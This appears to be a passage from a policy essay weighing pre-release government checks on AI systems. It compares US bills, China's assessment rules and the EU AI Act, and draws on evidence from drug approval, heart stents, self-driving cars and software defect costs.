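China comes closest to a compulsory check at launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 kinds of risk, including subversion of the state, discrimination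 and breaches of privacy. The procedure mainly tests what a chatbot will say, so a model could pass it and still be very good at hacking. It also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

### Three bills on blocking a release

By early December 2026 members of the US Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

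| Bill | Who tests | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal use as well as release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block one that seems unacceptably dangerous |

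The bills differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under MONITOR, a developer has to wait for approval, so a short-staffed agency would hold up safe models along with dangerous ones. Where the government only has the power to block a release, a staff shortage could let a dangerous model through. FRONTIER also lacks binding standards, so a developer cannot easily tell in advance what would get its model blocked.

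SAFE is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as having models tested before internal deployment. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. At the pace of 2026, companies could release several generations of models before then.

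None of the three has passed. Only SAFE has a Republican backer, and it is still a discussion draft. All three leave stronger state laws in place. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate Senate draft would override state AI laws in exchange for a similar federal power.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has outlined another approach, in which testing would be continuous. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide on how to divide the work. Government experts would test whether models can help with nuclear or biological weapons, where the government has knowledge that outsiders lack, while private testers might examine whether agents deceive their operators. This division seems sensible, since few people have clearance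 to work on weapons.

### Objections to government review

Secret rules make abuse easier. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. Some secrecy is useful, because developers could train for a published hacking test and attackers might learn from it. But the government can keep the test questions classified and still publish which models it reviews, how long reviews take and who made each decision. The think tank also wants Congress to require disclosure of any restriction, let developers challenge it in court, and perhaps give itself the power to overturn it.

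Political pressure is harder to rule out after the Fable episode. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". The newsletter Transformer suspected that the export controls were part of this dispute, while the Center for American Progress acknowledges that they may have been legitimate. Outsiders can't settle the question because the government has published no evaluation to support its decision.

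Before the order was signed, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that a formal process would reduce such pressure. Without one, the government still gets access to models, but through back channels and on terms that vary by case. Yet the Commerce Department acted against Fable ten days after the order was signed. A formal process protects developers only if it also limits what officials can do outside it.

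Testers may also have too little time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to pass a test has force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace. It adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be quicker and more independent than building an industry of private assessors from nothing. The 30 days cover only the period before release to trusted partners, so testers could continue while those partners use the model. Testers and defenders had about two months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable.

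The weakest part of the American system is its legal basis. Ball and Frazier looked for a law that would let the president order testing and found none that fitted well. The most likely candidate, the Defense Production Act of 1950, exists to secure supplies for national defence. It lets officials inspect a company's books and records, which is much less than requiring the company to hand over a model. They therefore proposed a voluntary test of two or three weeks. They expected companies to agree because none would want to have skipped the test if a wave of cyberattacks followed.

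Just Security argues that a voluntary scheme cannot bind unwilling developers, and that a cooperative company may change its mind. Export controls can bind them, but in June the government used these controls only after the release. A compulsory check before release would need a new law, which could be challenged under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. When officials license speech, US courts have generally required a quick decision and prompt access to a judge, neither of which Anthropic was guaranteed in June. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building both protections into any licensing system regardless.

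## What checking first costs

A regulator that can block AI systems can err by approving a harmful one or by holding back a good one. People harmed by an approved product can often identify it, as parents could after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects around 1960. Someone who dies because a useful drug came two years late usually never learns that it was on the way. An official who expects blame only for approving a harmful product has a reason to make the test too strict.

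According to a Cato Institute essay, some critics say US officials approve drugs too readily, others say they reject them too readily, and there is no obvious way to decide who is right. With AI, there can also be pressure to approve. The EU AI Act allows a provider to assess its own CV-sifting system, in which case the company making the decision profits if the system passes.

### When a check pays for itself

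Suppose 1,000 AI systems are awaiting approval and 50 are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous systems and wrongly stops 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Stopped | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |

About two-thirds of the systems that the test stops are harmless. The check may still be worthwhile, depending on three amounts. H is the average harm that a dangerous system would do if released, minus any benefits. D is the cost of wrongly delaying a harmless system, and T is the cost of testing one system. The check prevents harm of 45H and costs 95D in wrong delays plus 1,000T in tests, so it pays if

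45H > 95D + 1,000T

Dividing by 45 gives

H > 2.1D + 22.2T

If a wrong delay costs €200,000 and a test costs €20,000, the average dangerous system must do more than about €870,000 of harm for checking to be worth the cost. Tests account for half of that figure, even though each costs only a tenth as much as a wrong delay, because every system has to be tested.

Opponents of prior checks can fairly say that these assumptions are generous. If only 5 of the 1,000 systems were dangerous, each would have to do more than €8.9 million of harm to justify the checks. If the 855 harmless systems that pass also had to queue, at a cost of €50,000 each, the original break-even figure would more than double. A stricter test that caught 49 dangerous systems but stopped 285 harmless ones would catch four more dangerous systems and wrongly delay 190 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if each dangerous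 system would do more than €9.5 million of harm.

### What drug approval cost

In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, the US Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also gave the FDA control over clinical testing and removed the 180-day limit on its reviews. Peltzman (1973) found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the number of new chemical entities (drugs with a single formula not sold before) fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70.

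Peltzman estimated how many drugs would have appeared without the law by fitting an equation to data from earlier years. The equation used the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole drop to the law.

The loss of those drugs mattered only if they would have worked. Peltzman reasoned that if many new drugs before 1962 had been useless, their sales would have fallen as doctors learned from experience. Sales stayed fairly steady, so he concluded that most of the drugs were good. He valued the missing drugs by consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay above the price. The loss came to $300–400 million a year, far more than patients saved by avoiding ineffective drugs. Overall, the law cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on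 their medicines.

Peltzman's figures are open to objection. In his own comparison with Britain, the number of new US drugs fell by 54% relative to the British number, less than the 66% shortfall his equation implies for the same years. Peltzman replied that the US law had also deterred British firms, which sold many of their drugs in America. His estimate also leaves out drug safety, which he covered in a separate study that made the law look even worse.

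The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that doctors learn from experience which drugs work. Many patients recover anyway, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing. Peltzman found that 16 drugs that experts doubted lost about 13% of their market share a year, which suggests that doctors learn something, but later evidence on heart stents suggests they learn much less.

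### Heart stents in Europe and America

A coronary stent is a small tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compares the European and American stent markets from 2004 to 2013. European rules required evidence that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required evidence that it was effective. European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But 85% of the FDA-approved stents had a published clinical trial, compared with 20% of those sold only in Europe.

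Grennan and Town used monthly hospital purchases to test whether the extra trials gave doctors useful information. They compared stents already on sale in Europe that were also going through American trials with those that were not. European hospitals' use of the first group increased and became steadier over time. Use of the second group did neither, which suggests that doctors were learning from the trials and hardly at all from using the stents.

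The researchers then built a model to weigh better information against later access and the cost of trials. Total benefits to patients and manufacturers were highest when trials ran 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required. US policy was statistically indistinguishable from that optimum. Longer trials would have raised total benefits in Europe by about 4–6%. The gain was less than half as large when the researchers accounted for what Europeans were already learning from American trials.

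This finding contradicts the simple conclusion that more testing hurts patients, though it doesn't refute Peltzman, who studied other products in another period. Whether longer trials help also depends on their cost, which Grennan and Town assumed to be $1.6 million a month. At five times that cost, longer trials brought no overall gain if the expense also kept some products off the market. The model leaves out research that firms never start because they expect a long approval process. It also can't show what would happen without safety testing, since both regions required it. Grennan and Town advise care in applying the results to other products.

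The paper's most useful result for AI is that the best length of a trial depends on how uncertain the product's quality is. When the uncertainty was halved, extra testing brought almost no benefit. A hospital's third update to a well-understood scheduling tool would therefore need less testing than a new kind of diagnostic system.

### Releasing self-driving cars early

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model for estimating how many road deaths result from releasing self-driving cars earlier or later. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of its 500 scenarios:

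| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with the average driver | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars improve until they are about 90% safer than human drivers in 2035, so the public gets slightly safer cars immediately and very safe cars sooner. *The Enemy of Good*, the main report on this work, found no condition under which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long term, and at best the number was similar.

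This result depends on the assumption that cars need wide use to improve quickly. Users enter how fast the cars improve and how fast people buy them, so the model predicts neither. *The Enemy of Good* acknowledges that waiting might cause few extra deaths if cars could become much safer without wide use, but calls this implausible.

Waymo's record suggests that driverless cars could become much safer than human drivers without being widely deployed first. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's taxis were open to the public in only ten US cities as of early 2026. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are less than a ten-thousandth of that. Yet its cars already have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on comparable streets.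 Waymo did need public roads to achieve this, so its record supports a gradual release better than it supports either mass sales of barely safer cars or a long wait.

Releasing the cars early also requires checking that they are 10% safer, which test driving alone cannot show in advance. In Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017), a representative of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative", partly because experts did not agree on how to compare automated cars with human drivers.

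Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* treats a net reduction in harm as only a starting point. For example, a car could save many passengers but kill more pedestrians, and the total would not show the added pedestrian deaths. Waymo's cars do not have that problem, since Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Public reaction matters too. Barkenbus (2018) warns that pushing a technology on a sceptical public can set it back indefinitely, as happened with nuclear power. Kalra accepted that a backlash after one crash could stop the industry, and thought the right moment for release was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband was co-founder of a self-driving vehicle company at the time. RAND says that neither he nor the company influenced the work.)

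### What the AI Act may cost companies

The most quoted estimates of the AI Act's cost come from one study, which the think tank CEPS and two consultancies prepared for the European Commission before the Commission proposed the law in 2021. It estimated that compliance would cost up to 17% of the investment in an AI system. Mueller used the study in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* to predict that the Act would also cut AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which campaigns against heavy regulation of technology.

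CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that Mueller had applied the 17% to all AI spending. CEPS had meant it only for high-risk systems, which it assumed were about a tenth of the total, and only for firms that did not already meet any of the requirements. Counting only high-risk systems would by itself cut Mueller's €31 billion estimate to about €3 billion.

The cost to a small firm is harder to dismiss. CEPS estimated that a new quality management system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller's figure of up to €400,000 for a small business is roughly the higher set-up cost plus one year's maintenance. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff argued that the official estimate could leave this cost out because most companies that make AI already have such a system. A medical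 device maker probably does have one, but a start-up with six employees is less likely to.

A fixed cost burdens small firms most. A cost of €400,000 is 4% of yearly sales for a company that sells €10 million, but 0.04% for one that sells €1 billion. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, objected that the official estimate also ignored small firms that the rules would deter from investing in AI. Nobody can count these firms directly, because the investments they would have made never happened.

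For developers of the largest models, the cost looks small. The Future Society, a non-profit that was arguing for stricter rules, estimated it at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model in its *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), under the strictest draft then being considered. On the other side of the debate, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a German industry association's figure of €300,000 a year for certification and staff. All these figures are forecasts, because the duties for high-risk systems have not started yet.

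Open-source developers often have no sales revenue to pay for an assessment. The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from most duties unless they are high-risk or prohibited. A volunteer who publishes a finished CV sifter, which is high-risk, therefore has far more duties than one who publishes a general tool for reading text.

In the worked example, if compliance costs €400,000 per system, the check pays only if the average dangerous system would do more than €8.9 million of harm, even if delays cost nothing. The biased CV sifter cost 10,000 applicants €300 each, or €3 million in total, so the check would not pay. If the company spreads its quality system over ten products, the cost falls to €40,000 per product, and the check pays as long as a wrong delay costs less than about €1 million. The calculation includes only lost earnings, not the value of the right to equal treatment.

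### Innovation without permission

Supporters of permissionless innovation believe people should be free to try new technology without asking permission, and that anyone who wants to restrict it must show it does harm. Nobody needed a licence to launch a website, for example, and no official in 1995 could have predicted which sites would be useful.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Rules for Robots* that governments should prove AI poses a substantial problem before they look for a solution. It also argues that companies already have strong financial reasons to fix faults that could damage their reputation, and that rules often protect established firms by making it harder for new ones to enter the market.

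Early rules can also miss their target. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, gives the example of China, which issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media, on 25 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, and within a year China had brought in new rules for generative AI. Neuillé wants regulators and developers to work more closely together, and does not conclude that governments should stay out.

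The argument is persuasive for products whose faults are visible, mild and easy to reverse. It is weaker when the harm falls on people outside the company, such as job applicants who are rejected and never find out why. Requiring proof of harm also raises the Collingridge dilemma again, since the proof may arrive when people already depend on the product. The institute itself accepts that risks to human survival may need more aggressive measures.

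Checks can also help the companies that go through them. Grennan and Town estimate that the market for stents would shrink considerably without any testing, because many patients and doctors would choose another treatment over a product of unknown quality. A hospital that cannot judge a diagnostic system may buy one only if someone trustworthy has tested it. A check helps sales in this way only if it is informative. The provider of a hiring system awards itself the CE mark, so the mark gives a cautious buyer little reason to buy.

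### Whether late fixes cost more

Advocates of early checks often say that faults become many times more expensive to fix as a project goes on. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) traces the idea to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who described it in 1976. Synopsys, which sold tools for finding software flaws, repeated a claim credited to IBM that a fault found in testing costs 15 times as much to fix as one found during design.

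Tim Menzies and three colleagues looked for this effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence that later fixes consistently took much more effort. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2021) notes that most developers still believe in the steep rise, and that all four textbooks its author checked teach it. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, which examines 7,000 reported defects, calls claims that costs rise by orders of magnitude "hand waving". It adds that finding a fault early also costs money, and that some faults appear only when the parts of a program run together.

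The evidence that faults generally cost more to repair the later they are found is poor, which removes a popular argument for checking before deployment. But the studies measured programmers' work, not patients misdiagnosed by a faulty system or the cost of retraining a hospital's staff. Some AI faults may also be unusually hard to fix late. Correcting a line of code can take an hour, but removing unlawful data from a large model may mean training it again, and engineers cannot recreate logs that were never kept. The case for checking early should therefore rest on the harm a faulty system can do and how much people come to depend on it.

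### Cheaper ways to check

Regulators can save the most by testing only the systems with risky uses. Suppose they can sort the 1,000 systems by intended use into 200 risky ones, which include 45 of the 50 dangerous systems, and 800 others. Testing only the 200 catches about 40 dangerous systems and wrongly stops about 16 harmless ones. At the original prices, this is worthwhile if the average harm exceeds €175,000, compared with €870,000 for testing everything. However, four or five more dangerous systems reach the public than if all 1,000 were tested. Testing the other 800 as well would be worthwhile only if each dangerous system among them did more than €7.1 million of harm. The AI Act's risk categories follow this logic, and how well they work depends on how well legislators can guess which uses are dangerous.

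A time limit on reviews shortens the wait, including for systems that pass. Without one, delays can grow much longer. According to the Cato Institute, developing a new drug took a couple of years in the early 1960s and most of a decade by 1976, although longer trials contributed to this as well as slow officials. If a system can go on sale when time runs out, an agency with too few staff will let dangerous ones through unexamined. But if it still has to wait for approval, the deadline does little to speed up the review. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA works to agreed deadlines. This deals with the cause of the delay, but a flat fee would again be hardest on small firms.

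Provisional approval lets a product go on sale while its maker keeps collecting evidence. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper on the costs of FDA regulation, finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The makers had still tested those vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers, so the episode supports doing checks faster rather than skipping them.

Grennan and Town calculate that benefits from stents could rise by 15–18% if, at no extra cost, doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from trials. They found that doctors were learning practically nothing from ordinary use because nobody was systematically linking stents to patient outcomes. A regulator that approves an AI system provisionally should therefore specify what data the provider must collect and let the approval expire if the data do not arrive. Regulatory sandboxes can supply some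 of this evidence before a wider release. Provisional approval is unsuitable for published model weights because people would still have copies after the approval was withdrawn.
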